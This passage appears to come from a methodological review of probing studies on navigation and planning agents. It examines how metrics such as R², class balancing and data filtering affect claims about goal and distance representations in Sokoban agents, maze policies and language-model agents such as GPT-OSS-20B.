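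Suppose a probe has an average squared error of 9, which corresponds to a typical error of about three moves. If every distance from 1 to 20 is equally common, the variance is (20² − 1)/12 = 33.25, and

R² = 1 − 9/33.25 ≈ 0.73.

Now drop all states more than eight moves from the goal and suppose that the squared error stays at 9. The variance falls to (8² − 1)/12 = 5.25, and

R² = 1 − 9/5.25 ≈ −0.71.

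The probe's errors are the same size on both datasets, yet a paper could call it a success on one and worse than a constant guess on the other. Dropping long episodes or using smaller grids can have this effect. So can keeping only successes, if the agent tends to fail when it starts far from the goal.

Keeping only the detour states can also lower R² without any change in the probe's error. Distances in the 5×5 grid range from 1 to 8 moves, with a variance of 4.01, while the nine detour states are all 5 to 8 moves from the goal, with a variance of 0.89. A probe with an average squared error of 1 on both sets therefore has an R² of 0.75 on the whole grid and −0.13 on the detour states. This drop comes from the smaller variance and isn't evidence that the probe handles detours badly. Comparing the probe's error in moves with that of the Manhattan distance on the same states is a better way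 to judge how well it handles them.

### Balancing the classes

Class balancing changes how often each label occurs in the training data. If a grid has 110 open cells and one goal cell, a probe can classify almost every cell correctly without ever predicting "goal". Researchers often prevent this by upsampling, or repeating the rare examples until all classes are equally common.

This changes what the probe's answers mean. For a given set of activations h and a given cell, the odds that the cell is the goal and not an open cell are

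P(goal | h) / P(open | h) = [p(h | goal) / p(h | open)] × [n_goal / n_open],

where n_goal and n_open are the numbers of training examples. With the natural proportions, the last factor is 1/110. Balancing makes it 1, so it multiplies the odds by 110. A cell with true odds of 1 to 50 gets odds of 110 to 50, and the probe labels it "goal", although 50 of every 51 such cells are open.

Suppose the activations narrow the goal down to a 5×5 patch of open cells, each equally likely, so the true odds for each cell are 1 to 24. A probe trained on the natural proportions labels none of them "goal", so its recall is 0%. Given the same information from the activations, a probe trained on balanced data labels all 25 "goal", so its recall is 100% and its precision is 4%.

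When Arghal and colleagues trained their map probe, they upsampled every rare class to the size of the largest. The probe found the goal and the agent with high recall but low precision, because it gave these labels to several cells around the true location. They interpret this as a coarse internal map. But balancing would produce the same extra labels whenever the activations left a little uncertainty about the exact cell, so the number of labelled cells is a poor measure of how coarse the map is. They also measured the distance from the true goal to the cell with the highest goal probability, which is more useful here. Balancing raises the odds of "goal" over "open" by the same factor in every cell, so it has little effect on which cell ranks first.

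Subtracting log 110 ≈ 4.7 from the probe's score for "goal", without changing the score for "open", restores the natural odds between the two. Researchers can also leave the training data as it is and use a metric such as macro F1, as the Sokoban study did. If they upsample, they should split the data first so that copies of one example don't end up in both the training and test sets.

### Reporting four scores

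Researchers can measure a filter's effect by training one probe on filtered data and another on unfiltered data, then testing each probe on both datasets. Luo and colleagues tested one probe on all cells and on detour cells alone, which gives two of the four scores for a detour-cell filter. Jenner and colleagues report no probe scores for the puzzles they discarded.

All four scores are useful because the one papers most often report can be the least informative. Suppose each state has one optimal action, the agent takes it in 80% of states, and the filter keeps only those states. The table compares two networks. In network A, the activations contain only the action the agent is about to take. In network B, they also contain a separate signal that correctly identifies the best action 90% of the time, whether or not the agent makes a mistake. For simplicity, each probe uses whichever signal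 better predicts its training labels.

| Training states | Test states | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered | Filtered | 100% | 100% |
| Filtered | All | 80% | 80% |
| All | Filtered | 100% | 90% |
| All | All | 80% | 90% |

When the training data is filtered to exclude the agent's mistakes, the probe learns to read the chosen action in both networks, because the action always matches the correct label in that data. Testing this probe on all states still doesn't reveal the difference between the networks, which appears only when the probe also trains on the mistakes.

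The number of states kept belongs next to each score, partly because it lets readers work out the accuracy on the states that the filter removed. If the filter keeps a share f of the test states, then

accuracy on removed states = (accuracy on all − f × accuracy on kept) / (1 − f).

For the probes trained on all states, the formula gives (80 − 0.8 × 100)/0.2 = 0% for network A and (90 − 0.8 × 90)/0.2 = 90% for network B. It works for any score that is a plain average over states, such as accuracy or mean absolute error, but not for R² or macro F1.

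Filtering also shrinks the training set, and a probe may do worse because it was trained on fewer examples. Training another probe on a random subset of the unfiltered data, with the same number of states and grids as the filtered set, shows how much of the difference is due to size. The baselines also need recomputing for each test set, since the Manhattan strategy in the 5×5 grid scores between 0% and 65% depending on the filter.

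Each additional filter doubles the number of possible combinations, so reporting them all soon becomes impractical. Removing one filter at a time, and then all of them at once, is usually enough to find the one that changes the result. The reported counts should include the number of states that pass every filter, since this can be far smaller than the number that pass any single filter.

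## Findings in reinforcement-learning agents and small sequence models

The most detailed probing results on reinforcement-learning agents come from Sokoban, where the probes predict what the agent will do later in the episode rather than labels from a planning oracle. An accurate probe has therefore found information about the agent's future route, even if that route is a poor one. Exact distance labels are rare in this literature. Sakib and colleagues decoded exact maze distances, but almost any representation that identifies the goal allows this, so the scores are weak evidence about what an agent has learned.

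### Future moves in a Sokoban agent

The agent in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* is a recurrent network with three layers, which it runs three times before each move. Each run is called a tick. The input is an 8×8 board encoded as symbols, with seven possible contents per square. The agent gains 1 point for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for completing the level, and loses 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 for each step. After 250 million training steps, it solved 97.3% of unseen levels.

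Each square gets two labels based on the agent's later moves. One is the direction of the agent's next step onto the square, and the other is the direction of the next box push off it. Either label is "never" if that move doesn't happen. The table gives each probe's macro F1, calculated from the paper's F1 scores for the five possible labels (four directions and "never").

| What the probe reads | Agent's next step onto the square | Next box push off the square |
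|---|---|---|
| One square, raw board | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| One square, layer 1 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| One square, layer 2 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| One square, layer 3 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| 3×3 patch, raw board | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| 3×3 patch, layer 1 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 3×3 patch, layer 2 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| 3×3 patch, layer 3 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

The raw-board probe for a single square predicts box pushes poorly. It never predicts "up", "down" or "left", and its "right" predictions are correct 27% of the time. It has probably learned that a box off its target will have to move, but not in which direction. A probe of the same kind at the same square in layer 2 has an F1 above 0.9 for every direction.

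The gap between the best layer and the raw board narrows with larger patches. It falls from 0.63 with one square to 0.43 with a 3×3 patch for agent moves, and from 0.68 to 0.42 for box pushes. Giving both probes the immediate surroundings therefore removes roughly a third of the advantage, but the rest is still large.

To test whether the advantage comes from training or from the network's design, the researchers saved the agent every million steps during the first 50 million steps of training and fitted new probes to each saved version. The scores rose early, and after 50 million steps they were still somewhat lower than the finished agent's. If the architecture alone explained the scores, they would have been high from the start. However, the labels also changed during training, and a barely trained agent wanders, so its future moves are hard to predict from anything. A cleaner comparison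 would run the early networks on the finished agent's states and keep the finished agent's labels.

Probes scored slightly higher on simpler labels that record only whether the agent, or a box, will use a square again. The activations therefore encode the direction of travel almost as clearly as the set of squares on the route.

### How the decoded route develops

When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, it had 15 extra ticks, and the probes' scores rose over those ticks at every layer. The labels describe what the agent did after the wait, so the decoded route was getting closer to the route the agent eventually took.

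In a set of handmade levels, a box stands next to a target at the entrance of a corridor, and a second box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. The agent solved at least half of the levels without waiting when the corridor had length 2, but it needed two waiting steps to do so at length 10 and three at length 14. In the paper's illustrated examples, the route decoded early on includes the bad push. Over the following ticks, a second piece of route grows backwards from the far end of the corridor, and the bad push disappears from the plan once that piece reaches the entrance.

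This resembles breadth-first search from the goal, which also works backwards one square at a time. But the search stores a distance at each square, whereas the probes decode a direction, so the examples are no evidence that the network also counts the moves.

The decoded plans contain mistakes, mostly in the stretches where the agent walks without pushing a box. The researchers suspect that the network first works out the box routes and then adds the agent's walking where needed. Results from a network without recurrence, built from 24 blocks of layers, fit this idea. Its one-square probes for box pushes improve until about block 10, while those for agent moves improve until about block 16.

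Another version of the agent has nine recurrent layers and only one tick per move. In this version, probes clearly decode the box label only in layers 6 to 8, and the agent label only in layers 8 and 9. Probing only layer 3 would have revealed little, although the agent solved 94.2% of unseen levels.

### A weaker result in Mini PacMan

The same paper has preliminary results from Mini PacMan, where an agent eats food in a 13×13 maze while ghosts chase it. Probes for the direction of the agent's next step onto each square, the label that had worked in Sokoban, gave little evidence of a plan. After some experimenting, the researchers found that probes could decode labels restricted to the next 16 moves.

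A one-square probe predicted whether the agent would use a square within 16 moves almost as well as a 3×3 probe did. When the label included the direction, the 3×3 probe did much better. The researchers suggest that each square may encode only whether the agent will visit it, or that the direction may be spread over neighbouring squares. The first explanation would be enough to account for both results, because a 3×3 probe can often predict the direction based on which neighbouring squares the agent will visit.

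A label chosen after others have failed needs a fresh test, since its score may partly reflect the search for a label that works. Scores are also likely to be lower in this game because ghosts react to the agent, so the current board determines less of the future than it does in Sokoban. The decoded routes also often end at a nearby object, such as a pill that lets the agent eat ghosts. If the agent plans only as far as the pill, a label covering exactly 16 moves includes steps it hasn't planned yet.

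### Harder Sokoban levels

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained an agent of nearly the same design for 2 billion steps. It solved 99.3% of the standard test levels and 76.6% of a medium-difficulty set. They probed it on hard levels and again took the labels from its own later behaviour. Their one-square probes used all three layers at once, a total of 192 activations per square.

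| Label | F1 |
|---|---|
| Direction of the next box move from each square | 86.4% |
| Direction of the agent's next move from each square | 72.3% |
| Which box the agent will move next | 74.2% |
| Which target the agent will fill next | 54.3% |

These figures are not comparable with the macro F1 scores above. For the direction labels, Taufeeque and colleagues report one pooled F1 score, which presumably leaves out the "no visit" label. If it included that label, the score would equal plain accuracy, because each wrong answer would count once as a false positive and once as a false negative. A probe that always answered "no visit" would then probably beat 86.4% for boxes, since the precision and recall figures in the other paper imply that about 90% of its squares have no further box push.

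The next target is the most goal-like label in the table and has the lowest score. That score is even less impressive next to a simple baseline that marks every empty target as the next one. With four empty targets, one of its four answers is correct and it misses nothing, so its precision is 25%, its recall is 100% and its F1 is 40%. The baseline improves as the targets fill up. If a dataset contained equally many states with four, three, two and one empty targets, the pooled F1 would be

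2 × 4 / (2 × 4 + 6) ≈ 57%.

Marking every unplaced box would give a similar score for the next box, so 74.2% is a clearer result than 54.3%. The actual baselines depend on how long the agent takes to place each box.

The box-direction probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. This figure counts only moves the agent made, so unlike F1, it would not fall if the probe also predicted pushes that never happened.

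Taufeeque and colleagues dropped the first five steps of every episode because the plan was still forming, which probably raises the scores. The agent sometimes walks in a loop without touching a box, and most of these loops start within the first five steps. At the start of such loops, the F1 for box directions was 51%, compared with 68% at the same points in other episodes. The F1 then rose by 0.96 percentage points per step inside loops and by 0.60 outside them. The agent seems to use the loops as extra computing time. A probe for whether the agent was currently in a loop did poorly, with an F1 of 31.0% against 12.8% for always answering yes.

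A probe on all layers of a network without recurrence had an F1 of 84.5% for box directions, close to the 86.4% for the stronger agent on hard levels, although the network solved only 59.9% of a sample of medium levels. This result illustrates a weakness of behaviour labels, which count a predicted push as correct if the agent makes it, even when the push ruins the level. Oracle labels would show whether the activations also contain the correct push.

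Taufeeque and colleagues computed oracle solutions to the levels with A\* search, which took between a few seconds and 15 minutes per level on one processor. They used the results to check whether levels that were harder for A\* also required more waiting steps from the agent, and found only a weak relation. Labelling the positions the agent reaches after leaving the A\* solution would need many more searches.

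### Reading single channels

A probe with 192 inputs can combine weak signals, so it may compute part of the plan itself instead of reading it from the network. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by reading individual channels of the same network. Each of the network's 96 channels (32 per layer) has one activation per square, so it forms a map of the board.

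They inspected every channel and sorted them by what its activations tracked:

- 20 channels track future box moves in one direction.
- 10 track future agent moves in one direction.
- 29 combine several directions.
- 8 hold the agent's next action.
- 8 mark objects, mostly the targets.
- 21 show no clear pattern.

They then measured how well a channel's activations separate squares where the predicted move will happen from squares where it will not. Some channels did this well for moves up to about 10 steps ahead, and others for later moves, up to the end of the episode. The channels for the next action were close to perfect for that action and uninformative about later ones.

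Two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions, one after the other. The square-by-square labels record only the next push, so a probe trained on them cannot reveal the second. The network can represent both pushes because it has separate channels for near and distant moves. A long-term channel was active for the second push well before the first had happened, and the matching short-term channel became active only after the first push.

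Someone who sorts channels by eye, comparing 96 maps with many possible labels, will find some matches by chance. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore labelled channels automatically, by their predictive scores, in four networks from other training runs, and found similar results.

Some of the weights that connect these channels extend a route one square forwards from a box, and others extend it one square backwards from a target. Walls and other obstacles contribute negative values that stop the extension. These weights are better evidence of a link between the goal and the route than any of the probe scores, because they show how a target's location is used to compute the plan.

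### Value without a planning oracle

The Sokoban result closest to a distance probe concerns value, the agent's estimate of future reward. A second output, the critic, produces this estimate, which helps with training. In the 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the critic's output, so the labels were the agent's own estimates, not an oracle's answers or the agent's later actions. Probes on the whole board had an R² between 0.977 and 0.997, depending on the layer, while probes on single squares had an R² between 0.41 and 0.79.

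Averaging each activation over the board before fitting the probe hardly changed the result, which was between 0.952 and 0.995. The researchers think the probe indirectly counts the squares the agent will step on. Suppose a channel is 1 on every square of the planned route and 0 elsewhere. On a 10×10 board, its average is 0.20 for a 20-square route and 0.10 for a 10-square route. A weighted sum of such averages gives the length of the route, although no activation stores a length. A distance probe could succeed in the same way on any agent that represents its whole route on a map, so a high score would not show that the network has a separate estimate of distance.

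They also looked for separate values for competing plans and found none, so they conclude, with low confidence, that the network does not search by listing several plans and choosing the one with the highest value.

Many policy networks have no critic to supply labels. One proposal for finding value estimates inside such networks, starting from simple gridworlds, trains the probe v to be consistent from one step to the next. It minimises the average of

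[v(s_t) − (r_{t+1} + γ v(s_{t+1}))]²,

where r is the reward and v counts as 0 after the end of an episode. This condition alone is weak. Take γ = 1, a reward of −1 per move, and equally many episodes of four and eight moves. Let the probe output t − 6, where t is the number of moves made so far. It is wrong by two moves in every state. But its output rises by exactly one per step, as the true value does, so only the last step of each episode violates the condition. The average consistency loss is 8/12 ≈ 0.67, while the average squared error in the value is 4.

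The proposal's second loss term compares the probe's output with the reward the agent went on to collect, which would expose this probe. Both terms use the environment's true rewards, a drawback if the question is what the agent itself pursues. Two other terms need no rewards. One encourages the probe's output to vary between states, and the other requires the agent's policy to have a higher value than noisier copies of it.

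### Candidate goals in a crafting game

Sokoban is a favourable case because a simple probe would have to work out a lot from the raw board. Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft in which players gather resources, craft tools and fight monsters, is much less favourable. Researchers trained a transformer agent with about 5 million parameters on Craftax for a billion steps, then fitted linear probes for goals and intermediate goals that the agent might be pursuing.

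The probes were highly accurate, but so were probes on the raw observation, because the surroundings and inventory often make it clear what a player should do next. The researchers took this to mean that the agent does not reason with linear representations of these goals. The evidence supports only a weaker conclusion, because when a linear probe on the observation already scores close to the maximum, a real goal representation has almost no room to improve on it.

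To be informative, the test would need pairs of similar observations after which the agent acts differently. With the same inventory and surroundings, for example, an agent might head for water in one case and for stone in another. This agent also has access to its past observations, so its activations could differ between the two cases, while a probe on the current observation could do no better than chance.

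### Where the cheese is

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* gives direct evidence, without a probe, that the maze agent trained with cheese near the top right corner represents the goal's location. The agent's network has 15 convolutional layers, with 128 channels about halfway through. Each channel forms a coarse map of the maze. When the researchers moved the cheese, the activations in 11 of these channels visibly moved with it. In channel 55, the activations were positive where the cheese was and negative elsewhere.

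The label here is the cheese's position on the board. Recovering it is not very surprising, because the cheese has its own colour in the image and convolutional layers preserve positions. Even a network with random weights would have activations that shift with the cheese. Random weights are less likely to produce a map that marks the cheese and little else, but the researchers judged this by eye and reported no score comparing the trained network with an untrained one.

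Distance enters the study from the other side. The researchers used distances to predict the agent's behaviour, where a probe would use activations to predict distances. They fitted a logistic regression on 8,000 mazes and tested it on 2,000 more. It predicts whether the agent will reach the cheese, using four measurements:

- The longer the path to the cheese from the square where the two routes split, the less likely the agent was to reach it.
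- A longer straight line between the same two points also made it less likely, even with path length taken into account.
- The closer the cheese was to the top right corner, the more likely the agent was to reach it. This was the strongest factor.
- The farther the splitting point was from that corner, the more likely the agent was to reach the cheese.

If an agent only maximised discounted reward, its choices would depend on path length and not on straight-line distance. The effect of straight-line distance therefore suggests that visual closeness influences this agent, and a distance probe on its activations would need to be compared with both distances. The exact weights are less reliable because the four measurements overlap. The weight on the last measurement had the opposite sign to the one the researchers expected, but the expected sign appeared when they used that measurement alone.

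The regression is still a model of behaviour, like Brown and Young's model with one score per object. It could predict the agent's choices perfectly without showing where or how the network represents a distance.

### Goals in models trained on other agents' routes

Sequence models learn by predicting what comes next in recorded data, so the goals in that data belong to whoever produced it. The probes of the 2023 maze-solving transformers used the maze walls, which are known exactly, as labels, and they performed best on an early layer. This is evidence that the transformers represent a map of the maze, but a map is only part of what is needed to compute a distance.

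In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) looked for goals in a six-layer transformer trained on the recorded observations and actions of expert agents of varying quality. The agents solved gridworld tasks that required visiting coloured squares in a given order while avoiding walls and squares of other colours. The training data contained no rewards or descriptions of the task. The transformer learned to predict the next action and, as a secondary objective, the next observation.

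They then fitted linear probes to predict the expert's current subgoal, which in this gridworld is a pair of consecutive coloured squares. The label is the exact subgoal from the expert's task, not a distance or the model's own later behaviour. Decoding improved up to layer 4 and remained good in the last two layers. The probes also gave the correct subgoal more probability as the episode went on.

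The improvement over time is what one would expect if the model infers the subgoal from the expert's moves. An ideal observer would use Bayes' rule:

P(g | moves so far) ∝ P(g) × Π_t π_g(a_t | o_t),

where π_g(a_t | o_t) is the probability that an expert with subgoal g makes move a_t after observation o_t. Suppose there are two equally likely subgoals, one at each end of a corridor, and experts step towards their own with a probability of 0.9. After one step to the right, the right-hand subgoal has a probability of 0.90. After two, it has 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01) ≈ 0.99.

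In this example, no probe could do better than chance before the first step, so a low score early in an episode does not necessarily mean that the model or the probe failed. The right comparison is the best possible prediction at each step. A planning oracle could help compute this because it gives the optimal moves for every candidate subgoal, which would then be combined with an estimate of how often the experts deviate from them.

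If some orders of subgoals are more common in the training tasks, a probe could also predict the next subgoal partly from those already visited, even if the model had inferred nothing from the expert's latest moves. A baseline that receives only the list of visited subgoals would measure how much this helps. Another option is to test the probe on tasks with new subgoal orders, which Kobayashi and colleagues already use when they steer the model towards chosen subgoals.

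## Findings in language-model agents

A language-model agent receives its goal in the prompt, so decoding the goal's location from its activations is less surprising than decoding it from a network trained only on rewards. The harder question is whether the model uses the board and the goal to work out distances and good moves. Arghal et al. and Luo et al. both tested this with labels from a planning oracle. Although both studied GPT-OSS-20B, linear probes recovered the map poorly in one study and very well in the other.

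### How well GPT-OSS-20B navigates

Arghal and colleagues generated ten random grids for each combination of five sizes (7×7 to 15×15) and six wall densities, from an open room to a maze without loops. They had GPT-OSS-20B play each grid ten times. They set the model's reasoning effort to low because otherwise it did not finish reasoning on large, dense grids, even with 10,000 tokens.

The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on 7×7 grids to 78.7% on 15×15 grids, and from 100% in open rooms to 66.6% in the densest mazes. It also fell with distance from the goal. Rotating, reflecting or transposing a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference. This is consistent with an agent that responds to the layout and has no strong habit such as moving right.

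In another test, the board also contained a key. When a locked door blocked the route, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. Without a door the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. On an open board, about half of random moves would do so.

On grids with two equally short routes, the model took the one with the key in 67% of runs. Arghal and colleagues don't report how often it took the same route in matched grids without a key, so the model may have partly preferred the route itself. Its success rate was also lower with the key (71.4% against 75.5%), but with about 100 runs of each kind, the standard error of that difference is around six percentage points.

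Arghal and colleagues do not report testing whether the model also tracks its distance to the key in the grids with a key and a door. A probe could test this, because they have published activations from those grids and a planning oracle can compute distances to the key as easily as distances to the goal.

### The decoded map

The two-layer map probe was right about 70% of the time and did best on 11×11 grids. For the linear version, Arghal and colleagues report an average of 39.1% in the paper, but that appears to be the figure for 15×15 grids alone. In their conference poster, they give 20.3%, 28.7%, 31.6%, 27.6% and 39.1% for the five grid sizes, which average 29.5%. Random guessing among the five labels would score 20%.

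A rule that ignores the activations could beat an accuracy of 70%. The rule labels the outer ring of the board "wall" and everything inside it "open". In a 7×7 open room, it gets 47 of 49 cells right, missing only the agent and the goal. In a 7×7 maze of the usual kind, with rooms at every second cell, 17 of the 25 inner cells are open, and the rule gets 39 of 49 cells right, or 80%. The probe scored 72.4% on 7×7 grids.

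The comparison is a little unfair to the probe, because its training weighted all labels equally, which lowers its accuracy on common cells. The rule also never finds the agent or the goal, whereas the probe usually does. The probe's recall for the goal was between 83% and 99%, depending on grid size, but it labelled too many cells as the goal. Each board has one goal, so recall divided by precision gives the average number of cells labelled "goal" per board. The poster's figures give about 3 on 7×7 grids and 12 on 15×15 grids.

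The cell with the highest goal probability was the true goal on 80% of 7×7 grids and 20% of 15×15 grids. On average, the decoded goal was 0.78 cells from the true goal on 7×7 grids and 2.33 cells away on 15×15 grids. Always guessing the centre would be off by an average of 2.4 and 6.5 cells, respectively, if goals are equally likely to be in any inner cell. The probe therefore recovers the goal's approximate location, which is the clearest positive result in the study.

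The evidence about walls is much weaker. Arghal and colleagues conclude from the lower recall for walls that the model does not represent them in detail. Averaged over the five sizes, though, the poster's recall for walls is 72%, slightly higher than the 68% for open cells. Recall is also a poor measure here because the outer walls are always in the same place. On a 7×7 board with five inner walls, a probe that found all 24 outer walls and no inner ones would have a recall of 24/29, or 83%, the figure reported for that size. Inner walls cause the detours, so a separate score for them would show whether the activations contain what the model needs to plan a route.

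### After the model has reasoned

The two-layer probe's accuracy fell from 75% on pre-reasoning activations to 60% on post-reasoning ones. The pre-reasoning figures match the results for 11×11 grids, so the comparison probably covers only that size. Recall for walls stayed at 68%, but it fell from 81% to 51% for open cells, from 85% to 55% for the agent, and from 83% to 56% for the goal. The decoded goal also became more diffuse, with the probe labelling about 14 cells per board as the goal, up from about 6.

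Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's representations from the general environment towards choosing the next action. This is plausible, but the drop shows only that the map is harder to decode at three particular tokens. The model may still have access to it. A Transformer can attend to the activations it computed for earlier tokens, which do not change as it generates text, so it can retrieve the goal's location from the prompt's tokens without copying it to the tokens after its reasoning.

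### The next ten moves

The four-layer plan decoder predicted the model's next action with 54% accuracy after the reasoning and 40% before it. The next action is almost fixed once the reasoning ends, so 54% is low and probably understates how much information about that action the whole network contains.

For longer sequences, by contrast, predictions were more accurate before the reasoning than after it. The first four predicted actions all matched the model's in 13% of episodes before the reasoning and 9% after it. For five actions, the figures were 6% and 3%, and beyond about eight, both were close to zero. Arghal and colleagues interpret this as a shift from longer plans towards the immediate move.

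The paper compares these scores with random guessing, which gets all four actions right in 0.25⁴ ≈ 0.4% of cases. A better baseline would repeat the first action. When the pre-reasoning decoder got the first action right, it got all four right in 13/40 of episodes, or about a third. If the agent walks straight for four moves about that often, a decoder that knew only the first move could do equally well by repeating it. Matching the post-reasoning decoder this way would require straight walks in only a sixth of cases. The paper does not report how often the agent walks straight, so the result is good evidence that the next move is decodable but weak evidence for a plan beyond it.

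The decoder's estimates of plan length have a similar problem. Their median error was one step, and they averaged 4.81 before the reasoning and 5.05 after it. Both averages are close to the true average of 4.93, but always guessing 5 would also come close. The decoder gave the exact length in only 16% of cases before the reasoning and 19% after it.

### Distance to the goal

The distance probes are the most direct test of whether the model's activations contain the oracle's distance.

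| Probe | Stage | Average error in moves | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer | Before reasoning | 3.16 | 0.40 |
| Two-layer | After reasoning | 2.67 | 0.36 |
| Linear | Before reasoning | 3.40 | 0.42 |
| Linear | After reasoning | 3.13 | 0.47 |

Arghal and colleagues conclude from the lower errors that the model forms a more accurate representation of the distance by reasoning. The linear probe's average error and average squared error both support this. The two-layer probe's average error fell by 16%, but its average squared error rose by 7% if the test states were the same before and after reasoning. In that case, its estimates were closer on most states, or much closer on some, but its large errors grew.

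The paper gives no error for a constant guess or for the Manhattan distance, but the R² of 0.47 means that the root-mean-square error was 27% lower than with a constant guess.

No other result in the table substitutes for the missing Manhattan baseline, and an even simpler baseline, board size, might explain much of the result. Larger boards have longer routes, and a model can easily tell the board's size from the prompt. If the data covers all five sizes equally, the boards are open, and the start and goal are in random cells, board size alone predicts distance with an R² of about 0.27. Walls would change this figure, but it shows that the particular agent and goal positions may account for little of the reported 0.36 to 0.47. Arghal and colleagues have published their trained distance probes and evaluation results, so other researchers could add these comparisons.

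### Planning on the decoded map

A move that looks like an error may make sense if the model has a wrong picture of the board. To test this, Arghal and colleagues decoded a map at every step of an episode, placing the agent and the goal at their most probable cells. They then ran the planner on this map to check whether the model's move was optimal there.

| Grids | Moves optimal on the true grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | True errors that are optimal on the decoded map |
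|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9×9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11×11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13×13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15×15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |
| Density 0 | 100.0% | 94.6% | no errors |
| Density 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| Density 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| Density 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| Density 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| Density 1 | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

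Averaged over the five sizes, 82.5% of moves are optimal on the decoded map, as are 57.9% of the moves that are errors on the actual board. Arghal and colleagues conclude that an inaccurate or fuzzy picture of the board, rather than a lack of goal-directedness, can explain a substantial fraction of failures.

The 57.9% figure depends on the choice of rows and their weighting. The density rows average 61.1%. Weighting each row by its error rate gives 63% for the size rows and 51% for the density rows. The highest shares come from grids where the model rarely makes mistakes, and the lowest comes from the densest mazes, where it makes the most.

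The figure also needs a chance level, which the paper does not provide. Many wrong moves would be optimal on almost any inaccurate map. For example, on the 5×5 grid with the three-cell wall in front of the goal, consider an agent that represents the board perfectly but sometimes makes a random wrong move. If the probe locates the agent and the goal but misses all the walls, 12 of the 28 possible wrong moves into open cells (43%) are optimal on the decoded map. The test would then attribute 43% of the agent's errors to its representation of the board, even though that representation caused none of them.

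Errors that move the agent toward the goal raise the figure further. If an agent always reduces its Manhattan distance to the goal, all of its errors would be optimal on a map without walls. This holds whether the agent failed to represent the walls or represented them and ignored them. The test cannot distinguish these two cases when the probe tends to miss inner walls.

The densest mazes have only one route between any two cells, so each state has exactly one optimal action. If the decoded map were an unrelated maze of this kind, a random move would be optimal on it 25% of the time, and more often if the map were more open. So the 37.4% in the table is not far above chance. A fair control would take the true map, remove as many walls as the probe misses, move the agent and the goal by as much as the probe misplaces them, and run the same test.

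If the model acted on the decoded map, its moves should be optimal there more often than on the true grid. In ten of the eleven rows, they are optimal more often on the true grid. Averaged over the sizes, the share of moves that are optimal only on the true grid exceeds the share that are optimal only on the decoded map by 4.4 percentage points. The simplest explanation is that the decoded map is a noisy copy of the model's information about the grid. Arghal and colleagues give a similar explanation, that choosing a single cell each for the agent and the goal discards the probe's uncertainty.

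In the poster, Arghal and colleagues try to restore that uncertainty by accepting the 3, 5 or 10 most probable positions for the agent and for the goal, and they report that the decoded maps then explain more of the model's behaviour. But if a move counts whenever any combination of positions makes it optimal, adding candidates can never lower the score. Suppose the goal is two cells to the right of the agent in an open room, so that only RIGHT is optimal. If the cells directly above and below the goal are also accepted as goal positions, UP and DOWN become optimal too, and a random guess's chance of counting rises from 25% to 75%. With ten candidates for each position, there are 100 combinations. The paper describes an evaluation over all such combinations as rather loose and does not pursue it. The poster's curves would need a control that uses the same number of candidates around unrelated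 positions.

### Action values on partly observed grids

Luo and colleagues probe for the value of each possible move, which is closer to a decision. They use Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B on 5×5 grids, where an agent sees only adjacent cells. Each move's label is the negative of the distance that would remain after it, based on the map known so far. They held out 100 of the 1,400 maps for testing.

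The models navigated worse than one would expect on such small boards. Qwen2.5-7B reached the goal within 24 steps in 12.6% of episodes, GPT-OSS-20B in 54.6% and Qwen2.5-32B in 58.1%. All three often went back and forth between two cells, even after seeing the wall that made one of the moves pointless.

The models' activations nevertheless contained the known map. For each of the 25 cells, a linear probe predicted whether the prompt listed the cell as free, as an obstacle or not at all. For GPT-OSS-20B, the probe was right on 96.3% of cells and reproduced the entire map in 72.2% of states. For the two Qwen models, it reproduced the entire map in about 79% of states.

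The value probes did even better, ranking a best move first in 97.9% to 99.7% of states, depending on the model. On cells where a known obstacle forces a detour, the probe for all 25 distances had a far lower error than the Manhattan distance.

### Whether the prompt alone would be enough

The prompt already contains nearly everything a probe needs to rank moves. It gives the coordinates of the agent and the goal, the known free cells and obstacles, and whether each of the four neighbouring cells is free. A linear probe trained on these facts alone might rank moves almost as well as one trained on the activations. Luo and colleagues do not test this. Their only baseline for ranking moves on the grid is the Manhattan distance, which ignores even the blocked neighbours given in the prompt.

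It is easy to write down a strong competitor. Let the agent be at (x, y) and the goal at (x_g, y_g), with y increasing upwards as in their prompt. The scores are

- RIGHT: x_g − x
- LEFT: x − x_g
- UP: y_g − y
- DOWN: y − y_g

with 10 subtracted from any move into a neighbouring obstacle or off the board. Each score is a weighted sum of facts in the prompt. If the agent knows of no obstacles, the highest score always belongs to an optimal move, because it reduces the larger of the two remaining gaps.

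The rule also handles many obstacles. In an example from the paper, the agent is at (1, 1), the goal is at (1, 4), and the cell above the agent is blocked. LEFT and RIGHT tie for the highest score, and both are optimal on the known map because each leaves the agent four moves from the goal. The rule fails when the ranking depends on an obstacle farther away. In the walled 5×5 grid, an agent goes up from (3, 3), finds a second piece of the wall and comes back. It should now try DOWN, but the rule still gives UP and DOWN the same score.

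How impressive 98% accuracy is depends on how often such states occur in the test set. The rule might score 80% or 95%, and its score can't be determined from the published numbers.

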